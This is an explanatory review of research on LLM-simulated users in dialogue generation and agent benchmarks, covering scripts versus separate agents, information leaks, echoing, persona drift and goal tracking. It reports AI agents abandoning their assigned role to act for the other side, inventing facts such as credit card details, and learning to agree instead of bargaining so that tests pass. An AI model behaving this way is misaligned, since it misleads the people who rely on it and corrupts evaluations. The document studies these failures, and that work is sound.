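| Agents | Own goal | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mindreaders | Both | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script | Both | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Showing the separate players each other's goals closed about a third of the gap to the scripts for GPT-3.5 and nearly nine-tenths of it for Mixtral. The rest presumably comes from the instruction, which the model also conditions on. A model playing one character still has to pursue that character's goal even when it can see the other's, while a model writing the whole script doesn't have to take a side. The players also weren't fully separated, at least in the example prompt that Zhou and colleagues print for agents mode, which hides the other man's goal but lists his secret, that he is descended from an oil tycoon.

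A model that writes both sides of a conversation can use information that one of the characters shouldn't have. In one task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find one in common. On a scale from 0 (the start of the conversation) to 1 (the end), the mutual friend's name first came up at 0.13 in scripts written by one model and at 0.39 in conversations between separate agents. In one script, a character moves from small talk straight to "do you know Jacob?", and Jacob is the right name out of five. "Mindreaders", separate agents that can see each other's private information, did about as well as scripts on this task, so the difference came from access to that information.

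The other task is haggling over a second-hand item. Scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for conversations between separate agents. Mindreaders scored clearly below scripts even though they knew both target prices, so knowing the prices doesn't by itself explain why scripts reached agreement so often. A model that writes both buyer and seller can simply have them agree. No human bargainers took part, so the experiment doesn't establish which rate is closer to that of real bargainers.

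Graduate students who compared pairs of conversations nevertheless mostly preferred the scripted one and found it more natural. The separate agents wrote long, repetitive messages. A developer might therefore hope to combine the advantages of both by training a model on scripts and then using it as a separate agent.

Zhou and colleagues generated 1,252 scripts from 269 new scenarios and used them to train GPT-3.5. Each training example contained one character's goal and the conversation so far, and the model had to produce that character's next message. It was therefore learning to imitate messages whose writer had more information than it did. Its overall goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still below the scripts' score, and its messages became shorter and more natural. It barely improved on the mutual-friend task. It had learned to open with a name, but it couldn't see the other character's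 list of friends, so it had to guess, asking first about Chris and then about Demetrius. In haggling, its sales rate rose from 30% to 93%, which raised its score, but it had probably learned to agree rather than to bargain.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are long out of date, and these tasks involve no tools, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the flaw in the training examples would affect any model, because no model can learn how to find something out from a script whose writer already knew it. Zhou and colleagues also complained that researchers often fail to report which mode they used. They had to read the code for Generative Agents, a simulated village from 2023, to discover that its first version wrote conversations as scripts.

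Later work suggests that separate information is necessary for realistic conversation but not enough. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared human counselling conversations with synthetic ones, including 1,200 that they generated in one pass and 190 in which separate agents played patient and counsellor. They measured how much the counsellor's strategy $X_t$ helps predict the patient's next level of distress $Y_{t+1}$ once the current level $Y_t$ is known, written $I(X_t; Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)$. To find out how much of this was coincidence, they shuffled counsellor turns among patients at the same level of distress and the same stage of the conversation.

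Both arrangements could plausibly end with a calmer patient, but the two speakers did not respond to each other as people do in either one. Gong and colleagues attribute much of the apparent responsiveness to shared schedules or "joint authorship". A writer who has decided that the patient will recover can write good advice followed by relief, and the advice will seem to have caused the relief. Separate agents can create a similar illusion if both expect a counselling session to end well.

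### Training an assistant by self-talk

In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk*, Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on conversations between a simulated user and an assistant instead of on scripts. The user had a character and an intention, and the assistant had a workflow, a series of questions to work through. Although the method is called self-talk, the team used two models from the same family, a 30-billion-parameter model for the user and a 7-billion-parameter model for the assistant, and trained only the assistant. The characters came from a fantasy game, so the assistant might be a shopkeeper, a witch or a genie.

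Small models of the time could not follow a workflow from a written description. Ulmer and colleagues therefore stored it as a graph, with the assistant's questions as nodes and sample answers as the links between them. After each user message, a language model chose the closest sample answer, or none. If it chose one, the program put the next question into the assistant's prompt. Otherwise the assistant improvised and stayed at the same point in the graph.

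The team generated about 9,000 conversations, trained the assistant on a selection of them and tested it in 100 new ones. Training on all the generated conversations raised the average number of completed workflow steps only from 2.15 to 2.22. Training on the 5% that had completed the largest share of their workflow raised it to 2.54, and the share of conversations that reached a proper ending rose from 26% to 36%. Training on only the best 1% raised the average less, to 2.31 steps, probably because it left too few examples.

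With 100 test conversations, a rise from 26% to 36% could be due to chance. The measure of completed steps, which depends on word overlap with the workflow's questions, was used both to select the training data and to grade the result. Better support comes from nine human judges, who rated the assistant trained on the best 5% above the alternatives on five of six questions. But in one conversation, that assistant ignored its workflow after the first message. Another assistant, trained on conversations with at least five completed steps, returned to its opening question and got stuck in a loop.

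The term remained in use after these models. *TurnWise* (2026) applies it to training data that models produce by talking to themselves, and notes that more realistic user simulation creates its own problems, such as keeping the simulated user aligned with its goal.

### Drafting the whole dialogue and revising it

Keeping 5% of the conversations means generating twenty for each one kept. Cost is one reason why Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolACE-MT*, went back to writing whole dialogues. They also object that an assistant in a role-play cannot see the overall task, which makes its tool calls less consistent. Zhou and colleagues regarded this limited view as the realistic part of role-play. The disagreement is about purpose, since a training example should contain the right tool calls, while a test should show whether the assistant can find them.

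ToolACE-MT first has a model plan a few linked subtasks and write a complete draft of the conversation, including the tool results. Each user request must contain every value the tools need, which keeps the draft simple. The program then makes the conversation harder by replacing chosen turns. For example, to add a clarifying question, a model rewrites the request to leave something out, then has the assistant ask for it and the user supply it. In further passes, a model rewrites random turns for consistency, and a judge decides whether to keep each new version. Rules and language models check the finished dialogue.

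Nora's draft would begin with her order numbers and the white lamp. The revision might shorten this to "I want to exchange a lamp" and have the assistant ask for the details. But the prompt requires the user to give "a complete and accurate answer", so Nora would then supply everything that was missing, and the conversation would continue as drafted. Under this prompt, she could never be a user who volunteers no information.

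Zeng and colleagues compared the method with a role-play in which separate models played the user, the assistant and the tools. They used GPT-4o to generate 8,000 dialogues with each method, from the same tools and with the same final checks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on each set. The scores below come from τ-bench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common test of tool use.

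| Measure | Role-play | ToolACE-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to GPT-4o | 275,000 | 188,000 |
| Cost | $1,737 | $1,380 |
| Dialogues that passed the final checks | 61.1% | 72.3% |
| Coherence (entailment rate) | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| User messages per dialogue | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Trained model: BFCL, several turns | 31.4% | 40.3% |
| Trained model: BFCL, noticing that no tool fits | 90.1% | 72.8% |
| Trained model: τ-bench retail | 21.7% | 25.2% |

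ToolACE-MT costs about a fifth less than role-play. Role-play is expensive because each call resends the whole conversation, so total input grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. One would also expect more coherent conversations from a model that has access to everything.

The better scores are harder to interpret. On τ-bench, where the model talks with a live simulated user, the lead is only four retail tasks out of 115. The BFCL lead is larger, but it comes from the revisions. When Zeng and colleagues trained the model on drafts without revision or final checks, its multi-turn score fell to 20.9%, well below the score with role-play data. Many of these drafts were too simple or contained mistakes. The role-play dialogues were not revised in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show that whole drafts are the better starting point. The model trained on ToolACE-MT's data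 was also much worse at recognizing when no tool fitted the request.

One of the final checks rejects dialogues that mention an ID missing from the earlier conversation. This catches an assistant that uses an order number nobody has given it, and such invented values caused about half of all failures under the rules. The check cannot catch Nora's leaked order number because the number is already in her opening message, so the assistant's tool call appears justified.

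### Leaks between separate roles

In *Close the Loop*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the roles separate. Their system, InfTool, has a simulated user, an assistant and a model that plays the server behind the tools. A planner divides the facts into those the user knows and those the user doesn't. In their example, a logistics coordinator knows the weight and route of a shipment of frozen goods but not the cost, so the user has a reason to talk to the assistant.

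The division is sensible, but in the published example the record that sets up the user also names the tool for getting the missing price, `get_freight_quote`, so the user may phrase the request to suit the tool. The same record gives the weight as 500, while the goal and the conversation give it as 50 kg. Invented details were also harder to repair in multi-turn examples, where InfTool's checks corrected only 12% of those they found (410 of 3,399), compared with 88% in single-turn examples. Li and colleagues had to discard many of the multi-turn conversations.

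Li and colleagues report that training on InfTool's data raised a raw 32-billion-parameter model's BFCL score from 19.8 to 70.9. A more useful baseline is the version that the model's developers had already trained to follow instructions, which scores 62.2, or 8.7 points less than the InfTool-trained model. On ordinary multi-turn tasks the gap between these two versions was larger, at 32.0 versus 59.0. Li and colleagues did not compare role-play with one-pass writing, and the gains also depended on reinforcement learning and a cleaned-up list of tools, so it is unclear how much the separate roles contributed.

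Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, added a separate user for a different reason. In their first pipeline, a capable model completed complex tasks with hardly any conversation, which they called an "efficiency trap". They then gave the goal to a simulated user who asked for only one or two things at a time. The average dialogue grew from 12.8 to 21.8 turns, but the number of tasks it covered also rose, from 1.6 to 2.5, so the number of turns per task increased by only about a tenth. Their simulated user also reads the tool results to decide what to ask next. In Nora's shop, it would see that black had sold out before the assistant said so.

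A player can give its information away in conversation even when the prompts are perfectly separate. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,410 dialogue tasks for pairs of agents that held sensitive information. Leakage was up to three times as high after six turns as after one, and more capable models leaked more. The paper studied personal data, but a simulated user can reveal a fallback in the same way, for instance by opening with "black, or white if you're out". In the formulas, the fallback then moves from $x_U$ to the shared history, where the assistant can use it. Copies of one model can also drift into each other's roles, however the facts are divided between them.

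### When one-pass writing is acceptable

A model that writes both sides of a conversation in one pass can produce only stored dialogues, not a live test. These dialogues are poor evidence about an assistant's questions or searches when the writer did not need to ask or search.

Whether one-pass writing suits training data depends on what the assistant should learn. If the user would naturally state everything in the request, as in "cancel order 1001", the model's extra knowledge makes little difference. One-pass writing is then an efficient way to teach the format and order of tool calls, provided that a program runs the calls or at least checks their values. It is a poor way to teach an assistant to ask questions, look things up or negotiate, because the model writing the conversation already knows the answers and doesn't need to do any of these.

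Planning is the only job that requires access to all the information. In the benchmark by Gholami and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o-mini writes both the opening requests and the context withheld from them. Without the information that black is out of stock, Nora's planner could not have given her a fallback that the test would use.

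## Role confusion and drift when a model talks to itself

Separate instructions keep Nora's facts apart from the shop's, but both sides still run on a model trained to be the assistant. Luo and Laban propose three reasons why such a model simulates a customer poorly.

The first cause is the chat format. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages labelled "user" or "assistant", and has learned to write the next "assistant" message. If the program sends Nora's model the shared transcript unchanged, Nora's own messages are labelled "user" and the shop's are labelled "assistant", so the model's next message looks like a continuation of the shop's side. Training adds to the problem because it rewards suggestions, explanations and a cooperative tone, and gives a model little practice at asking, objecting or being difficult. Each side also responds to the whole history, including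 the other's messages. If Nora's model offers advice once, that advice stays in the history, and both sides may then treat it as normal.

These are hypotheses, but independent evidence supports the second. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 characters and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The main difference between characters was how closely they resembled the default assistant. Bounded tasks and how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant, while emotional or philosophical conversations moved them away. Lu and colleagues call that movement "persona drift", but a simulated customer has the opposite problem of moving toward the assistant. Returning a kettle is a bounded task, so it may well move Nora's model toward the assistant, although the models in the study's conversations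 were playing the assistant, not the customer.

Three kinds of failure can follow:

| Failure | What happens | Example from Nora's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Role confusion | The simulated user behaves like the assistant, or the reverse | "I've submitted your return. Can I help with anything else?" |
| Persona drift | The simulated user is still the customer, but no longer the kind of customer in its instructions | "Thank you so much for checking! White would be lovely, and I'm happy to send any details you need." |
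| Echoing | A form of role confusion in which one side takes over its partner's language, viewpoint or aims | After the shop mentions brass: "Brass is our most popular finish. I'd recommend the upgrade." |

Role confusion can spoil a test directly. The model playing Nora has no return tool, so if it writes that the return is done and the assistant therefore doesn't process it, the database never changes and the assistant fails. *EgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, therefore fails any simulated user that produces a line such as "I will place the order for you". A simulated user can also stay in role as a terse customer but leave out the lamp. That is a loss of the goal and calls for other remedies.

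*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that found swapped roles in conversations from CAMEL, a 2023 system in which one model instructs another. In one conversation, an accountant was supposed to give an actor bookkeeping tasks, but by the ninth message the accountant was promising to enter the expenses and the actor was asking for the next request. Swaps were rare in the first six messages. Conversations with a swap averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 overall, though longer conversations also have more opportunities for a swap.

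### Echoing between customers and sellers

The closest evidence to Nora's shop comes from *Echoing*, which covers more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent. The customers booked hotel rooms, bought cars or ordered supplies, and the sellers had tools for checking stock and prices. GPT-4o then checked each completed conversation for a speaker who had taken on the other's identity. It agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of the cases they checked. In one example, a customer agent booking a hotel began proposing a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel agent accepted.

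The rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model playing the customer. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations across the three kinds of business, and GPT-5 in 2–10%. Models that did extra reasoning before each message echoed only slightly less often on average (32.8%) than those that didn't (37.7%). Telling the customer that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue did not solve the problem either.

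Customers echoed more often than sellers, as one would expect if training favours the seller's role. But the experiment used 22 customer configurations and only three seller configurations, so some customer models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash, never played a seller.

*Echoing* also warns that checks of task completion miss these failures. The results support this, because the paper searched for echoing only in completed conversations, so every case it found would have passed such a check. The reason the paper gives is that 93% of all conversations ended in a transaction, but that figure doesn't show how often an echoing customer still completes a purchase, since the incomplete conversations weren't searched.

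### Relabelling the history in SPASM

Luo and Laban's SPASM addresses the labels. It chooses traits at random, rejects implausible combinations such as an 18-year-old student planning for retirement, and has a model turn an accepted combination into a persona. A "client" with this persona then talks to a "responder" about a problem, and a separate model decides when the conversation has ended.

The program stores the history by speaker, without the labels "user" and "assistant":

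$$\mathcal{H}_t = \big((s_1,c_1),\ldots,(s_t,c_t)\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the speaker of message $k$ and $c_k$ is its text. Before calling agent $i$, the program replaces each speaker's name with a label relative to that agent:

$$\phi_i(s_k)=\begin{cases}\text{SELF} & \text{if } s_k=i\\ \text{PARTNER} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The program would mark Nora's "Same lamp in black" SELF when it calls Nora's model and PARTNER when it calls the shop's, without changing the words or their order. Luo and Laban call this egocentric context projection.

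To measure persona drift, they ask the client three questions before the conversation and again during it: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. The questions go out in separate calls, so the answers never enter the conversation. An embedding model $E$ converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar meanings giving similar lists. If $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer and $A^{(t)}$ the answer at turn $t$, then

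$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1-\cos\!\big(E(A^{(0)}),E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, and can in principle reach 2. It measures how the client describes itself when asked, which may differ from how it behaves. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models kept describing their persona correctly while their spontaneous behaviour moved away from it.

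Luo and Laban compared relabelled history with an ordinary transcript, using 50 personas and three conversations per persona, each with at most 20 messages. They measured drift in three models on three questions. Relabelling reliably reduced drift in eight of the nine comparisons, all except DeepSeek's answers about motivation, but the reductions were at most 0.042. The largest effect, on GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress, was three-quarters of a standard deviation.

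The effect on echoing was much larger. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabelled history. In one conversation with the ordinary transcript, a client overwhelmed by financial planning asked for help, then said to the responder in its next message, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" It later added "I'm here for you", and the responder thanked it.

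Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to customer service. The responder was prompted to talk like an ordinary person, "as a peer", and to avoid structured advice, so the two roles were already close. A shop assistant with tools and a policy is easier to tell apart from a customer. The baseline was also weak, because a program can swap the "user" and "assistant" labels before calling the simulated user. Luo and Laban didn't test this, so it's unclear whether SELF and PARTNER work any better. Correct labels alone are probably not enough, since the agents in *Echoing* each kept their own version of the history and many still echoed.

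### Same-model and mixed pairs

Luo and Laban also generated 45,000 conversations, 5,000 for each of the nine ways to pair three models as client and responder. They embedded everything the client wrote in a conversation and checked whether the ten conversations from one persona lay close together. Their silhouette score compares $a$, the average distance to other conversations with the same persona, with $b$, the average distance to those of the nearest other persona:

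$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and well separated. The table gives this score for each pair, and then the rate of echoing that annotators found with the ordinary transcript.

| Client | GPT-4o-mini as responder | DeepSeek-V3.2 as responder | Qwen-Plus as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.60; 82% | 0.10; 63% | 0.36; 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.68; 12% | 0.39; 41% | 0.49; 24% |
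| Qwen-Plus | 0.62; 9% | 0.37; 33% | 0.44; 19% |

Luo and Laban conclude that pairs of the same model give more compact persona clusters, but their figures support this only for GPT-4o-mini clients. DeepSeek clients scored lowest when they talked to another DeepSeek, and the two highest scores in the table come from mixed pairs. The responder seems to matter more, since every client scored highest when GPT-4o-mini responded. Luo and Laban also note the responder's influence.

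It's debatable whether compact clusters are a good thing, because the score rises both when a client keeps to its persona and when it tells nearly the same story in all ten conversations. The subject matter also raises the score, since each persona comes with a single problem, and ten conversations about one person's pension will resemble each other whoever writes them. The personas stayed distinct from one another, with the distance to the nearest other persona around 0.5 in all nine pairings. But the distance within a persona was only 0.09 when GPT-4o-mini played both sides, so the ten conversations within each persona may have been too alike. If Nora asked for her refund in almost the same words ten times, a developer would have ten copies of one test. To distinguish this repetition from consistency, we would need to know how much ten people vary when they all receive Nora's instructions.

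The evidence from echoing rates against same-model pairs is also mixed. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek clients echoed most when paired with a copy of themselves, but Qwen clients echoed most with DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini was a poor client with every partner. A developer would do better to test the model that plays the client than to assume that two different models will keep their roles.

### Assistant bias inside the simulator

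A simulated user can keep its role and still sound like an assistant. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the source of this bias in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. They took 720 real chatbot conversations on varied subjects and had the model reflect on each one twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. If $h(d,\cdot)$ is the model's activation at the start of its reflection on dialogue $d$, the role vector is the average difference over the set of dialogues $D$:

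$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\big(h(d,\text{user})-h(d,\text{assistant})\big)$$

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its subject should largely cancel out. The researchers could then push the model toward the user's role while it wrote, by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Applying the vector at one layer of the network with $\alpha=0.3$ made the model's requests shorter, more casual and less dense. A judge's rating of how user-like they were rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5, and applying the vector in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed modestly away from most assistant-like traits, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". This is good evidence that the model represents the two roles differently and that the difference affects its writing.

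It's less clear that steering produces a realistic user. In a test of when real users gave up on a chatbot, the model predicted an early exit in 48.4% of conversations without steering and 66.8% with the strongest steering, but it named the right turn in only 4.4% of cases either way. When the model played a student in maths tutoring, steering raised its overall similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. The score reached 3.50 without steering when the prompt described the individual student, gave the right message length and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

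Strong steering also exaggerated the simulated student's doubts and mistakes. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, the unsteered model in 39.4% and the strongly steered one in 57.2%. Mistakes rose from 12.7% to 24.7% with strong steering, against 9.7% for real students. Misunderstandings moved closer to the human rate, but individual profiles became harder to recognise. Strong steering might similarly make Nora more convincing as a customer but harder to recognise as Nora.

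Jeong and colleagues found the vector more useful as a measure. Activation in the user direction correlated with how realistic a conversation was, at 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length. It also fell as conversations went on, with all four prompts used to describe the user. Its correlation with interaction style alone was only about 0.20, so the measure mostly picks up how a user writes. Most of the experiments used a single small model, and none tested customer support.

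### Where long conversations settle

The responder's influence in SPASM has a parallel in debates between models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models argue for and against 20 controversial proposals in 20-turn debates. They compared debates between copies of one model with debates between different models, and subtracted the average for its topic from each message's embedding. They use "attractor" to mean a set of habits that a model's conversations settle into regardless of topic.

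Ko and Geiping's measure of separation is weak evidence for such states. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the squared spread of one model's final messages, and they treat a result above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the distance between two groups always includes the spread of both, so two groups that overlapped completely would score 2 if their spreads were equal. Four of the eight models scored below 2. It is more convincing that debates with three different random seeds ended in similar places, and that models also separated when neither side had a position to defend. Each model also had recognisable habits. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model.

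Models also pick up these habits from their partners. Across 17 mixed pairs, the two models' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. The figure ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. The influence was often one-sided. GPT-4.1-nano moved most toward its partners and Claude Haiku moved least. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation more.

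If the same happens in customer service, two assistants under test will face slightly different versions of Nora, even with identical instructions. A flattering assistant may get a warmer customer than a blunt one. Using a different model for the customer doesn't remove this effect, and may make one side easier to influence than the other. But the debates had no tools or task to finish, and they ran for more turns than most refunds need.

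### Reminding the model who it is

A developer who can't change the model can repeat its instructions. Leins and colleagues compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations, each 28 turns long, between a simulated student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and a friend, about school. After every four turns, four models rated the symptoms visible in the latest messages on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

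Some simulated students received reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. Others received one only when their score had moved too far from its starting value. The reminder either repeated the whole persona or told the model, in two sentences, to remember it. In another version, a second model compared the student's current symptoms with the earlier ones and wrote a specific correction.

| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline, fixed schedule | Reduction when triggered by drift |
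|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 22% | 27% |
| Whole persona | 35% | 38% |
| Specific correction | Not tested | 87% |

Reminding the model only after it drifted had no reliable overall benefit over a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, typically four or five instead of three, for both the short reminder and the whole persona. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder. The specific correction worked best by far, but it had an unfair advantage because the model that wrote it was given the same symptom ratings that determined the result.

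The decline may not be entirely a fault. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a real student who had already described losing her homework might move on to something else. Leins and colleagues stress that "stability is not validity", since a reminder can preserve a bad imitation as well as a good one. Still, the simplest option is easy to use for Nora. Every few messages, the program can resend "a person of few words who volunteers no information" without showing it to the assistant.

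*Echoing* tested a stricter reminder that made each agent state its role in a separate field before every message, and the rate of echoing fell to about 9%. This test left out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, so the 9% isn't directly comparable with the overall averages. Refreshing the agents' identities every few turns worked less well and led to disordered conversations.

### What carries over to short tool-use dialogues

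Most of this evidence comes from advice, tutoring, debates and chats between friends. Nora's conversation lasts about five exchanges, while echoing began on average at turn 7.6 in the sales conversations. It started earlier with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, around turns 3 and 4, but those models rarely echoed. The sellers were also trying to maximise revenue, so there was more bargaining than at a returns desk. In *Echoing*'s medical consultations, where nobody was selling anything, echoing was much less common.

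A task may help a simulated user keep to its goal but not to its persona. Leins and colleagues suggest that the assistant's questions in a task-oriented conversation can direct the simulated user back to its goal, as when the shop asks which lamp Nora wants. But *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models lost their personas faster in goal-oriented dialogues than in conversations about the persona itself. The model playing Nora might therefore complete the exchange correctly while becoming chattier and more forthcoming.

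Direct measurements from tool-use benchmarks are scarce, but they suggest that outright failures can be rare. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where an agent asks a simulated user for help during its tasks, reviewers judged only 4 of 312 user replies to be wrong. Even so, one agent's task score rose from 39.2 to 44.5 when the user's model was changed from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured drift on τ-bench by comparing the word probabilities of simulated users running on smaller models with those of GPT-4.1, and it tested goal reminders at turns 4 and 7. Because the reference is another model, a small distance from GPT-4.1 doesn't show that a simulated user resembles a customer.

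The bias toward helping can appear even in a short conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users on τ-bench were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. The model playing Nora is unlikely to slip into the assistant's role within five exchanges, but it may give her postcode without being asked. This would help a careless assistant pass, as a fixed script can.

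## How a simulated user is kept on task

A model can stay in role as Nora and still fail to get her lamp exchanged. Suppose the assistant has just written that it can refund the kettle to her card, and that the lamp is sold out in black but available in white or brass. To produce Nora's next turn, the model has to read this reply, update which parts of her goal are done, choose what to reveal, write the message and decide whether to end the conversation. A plain prompted simulator does all of this in a single call. It keeps no separate record of which parts of the goal are done, so each turn it has to work out from the transcript what Nora still needs.

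| Step | Error | Example | Likely effect on the assistant's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reply | Accepts a wrong result | Nora agrees to store credit for the kettle | Fails, where an objection might have led to a correction |
| Update the goal | Forgets or confuses a request | Nora asks to return the lamp as well | Fails |
| Choose what to reveal | Reveals everything at once | Nora opens with her postcode, her card and "white if black is gone" | May pass without asking or checking anything |
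| Write the message | Invents a fact | Nora gives an order number that doesn't exist | Loses turns, or fails |
| Decide whether to stop | Stops early | Nora sends "Yes, go ahead" with the stop marker attached | Fails before it can call the tool |
| Decide whether to stop | Never stops | Nora keeps asking for a black lamp | Reaches the turn limit |

In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri and colleagues sorted the failures they found in about 50 conversations by type. Forgotten or confused requests made up 33% of the failures. In another 23%, the simulated user contradicted its instruction, for example by inventing credit card details the user was supposed not to have. Stopping too early or too late accounted for 21%, running out of turns for 12%, and getting stuck on one part of the goal, or stopping after it, for 11%. The simulated users ran on two small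 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so these figures are a better guide to what goes wrong than to how often it happens with a current model.

### Keeping a record of the goal

Mehri and colleagues give the simulated user the record it lacks. A language model splits the instruction into small parts, and after every exchange it updates the status of each one. For Nora, the record would look like this just after she learns that black is sold out:

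| Part of the instruction | Kind | Current status | How the status changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the kettle; exchange the lamp | Task objectives | Incomplete | To attempted, then complete |
| Refund to her credit card | Requirement | Incomplete | To attempted, then complete |
| White if there is no black | Preference | Misaligned | To aligned once she says so |
| Both items have arrived | User profile | Aligned | To misaligned, permanently, if she contradicts it |
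| Volunteers no information | User policy | Aligned | To misaligned, permanently, at the first slip |

"Attempted" means the user has made a proper effort but something outside their control prevents success. It lets Nora move on from a request that the shop can't fulfil and keeps the assistant's failures from counting against her.

If $C_{i-1}$ is the conversation so far and $S_{i-1}$ the latest record, a plain simulator $U$ writes its next message as $u_i = U(C_{i-1})$, and the tracked one as

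$$u_i = U(C_{i-1}, S_{i-1})$$

This takes extra model calls at every turn. To avoid them, the team generated conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model that could see the record and wrote out its reasoning about the record. They trained two small models on these conversations, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Each message earned a reward of 0.5 for each of five conditions it met, with one condition for each kind of part. The trained models work without an external record.

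The score is the share of parts that end as aligned, attempted or complete, averaged over the five kinds. Compared with plain prompting, supplying the record raised the score by up to 5.4 points, the first round of training by up to 11.0 and the full procedure by up to 14.1. Across five models and three sets of tasks, the record alone raised the score in 11 of 15 combinations and lowered it in three. The largest drop was from 83.0 to 73.9, for Gemma-3-27B on a set of travel and booking goals.

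The average also combines failures that matter to a test with failures that may not, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean fewer ruined tests. On τ-bench, the prompted models attempted or completed at least 94% of their task objectives without any help, but followed their rules of behaviour only 37–66% of the time. Much of the measured misalignment was therefore about manner, and a simulated user who talks too much can still lead the agent to the correct final database. People agreed with the automatic tracker least often about these rules (72.7%, compared with 85.7% overall).

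Karthikeyan (2025), in *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation*, tested a narrower record, a list of the items a restaurant has confirmed next to those the customer wants. The system, from the restaurant software company Toast, has three agents. One updates the list from the restaurant's messages, another picks a mood and a way of ordering that suit the persona, and the third writes the customer's message. In 60 simulated orders, the match between confirmed and wanted items rose from 0.608 with a single prompted model to 0.785 with all three agents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent that updates the list gave the same 0.785 without the mood agent, while the mood agent alone gave 0.602, so the whole gain came from the record.

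Karthikeyan also reports that a composite score doubled, from 0.404 to 0.818. But nearly half of that increase comes from an "explainability" component that is zero by definition for a system without tools. The full system used more than twice as many tokens as the single model and took 23 seconds per response instead of 5.

### Revealing a little at a time

Even with a record of what remains, the simulated user has to choose how much of it to mention. Cho and colleagues prompt the model to review the assistant's earlier messages, see which parts of the task are done, and ask for only one or two of the others. Nora, for example, might finish dealing with the kettle before she brings up the lamp. If the model isn't sure that the goal has been met, it should ask the assistant to confirm instead of ending the conversation.

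The benefit was measured in assistants trained on the resulting conversations. Two Qwen3 models trained on data with incremental requests solved 30.7% and 34.2% of τ²-bench's 114 telecom tasks, compared with 24.5% and 26.3% after training on the team's earlier data, a gain of seven and nine tasks. Data from tools that ran on real databases raised the results further, to 35.1% and 40.4%. These results don't measure whether the simulated users made fewer mistakes. Generating a sample also took 4.11 seconds instead of 0.64.

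In ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues have the program control when the simulated user may reveal details. Each opening request leaves out two to four of them. For example, one user asks when "a big game" is on, and the program holds back the words NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. If the assistant asks the user a question, the program gives the user model these details and tells it to reveal the relevant ones naturally, not all up front. If the assistant gives a final answer, the program uses a different prompt to have the user model make a follow-up request.

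Even so, when one assistant asked which sport or game the user meant, the reply contained all four details. The program can control when the model may reveal details, but once they are in the prompt, only the model's own behavior limits how many it reveals.

### Checking a message before sending it

ToolTurns adds two steps before a message enters the conversation. A checker compares the draft with the conversation and looks for eleven kinds of fault, including repeated requests, unanswered questions and thanks for information the assistant never gave. If it finds any, a fixer rewrites the draft while keeping its intent. The same model, Qwen3-32B, writes, checks and fixes the drafts.

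Gholami and colleagues ran this process on 1,272 draft messages. The checker flagged 543, and the fixer changed 536. A separate set of fixed rules found 335 defects in these drafts before the changes and 197 afterwards, a reduction of 41%. The number of defects stayed the same in most messages, fell in 167 and rose in 37. In a blind comparison, people preferred the revised message in 76 of 120 pairs.

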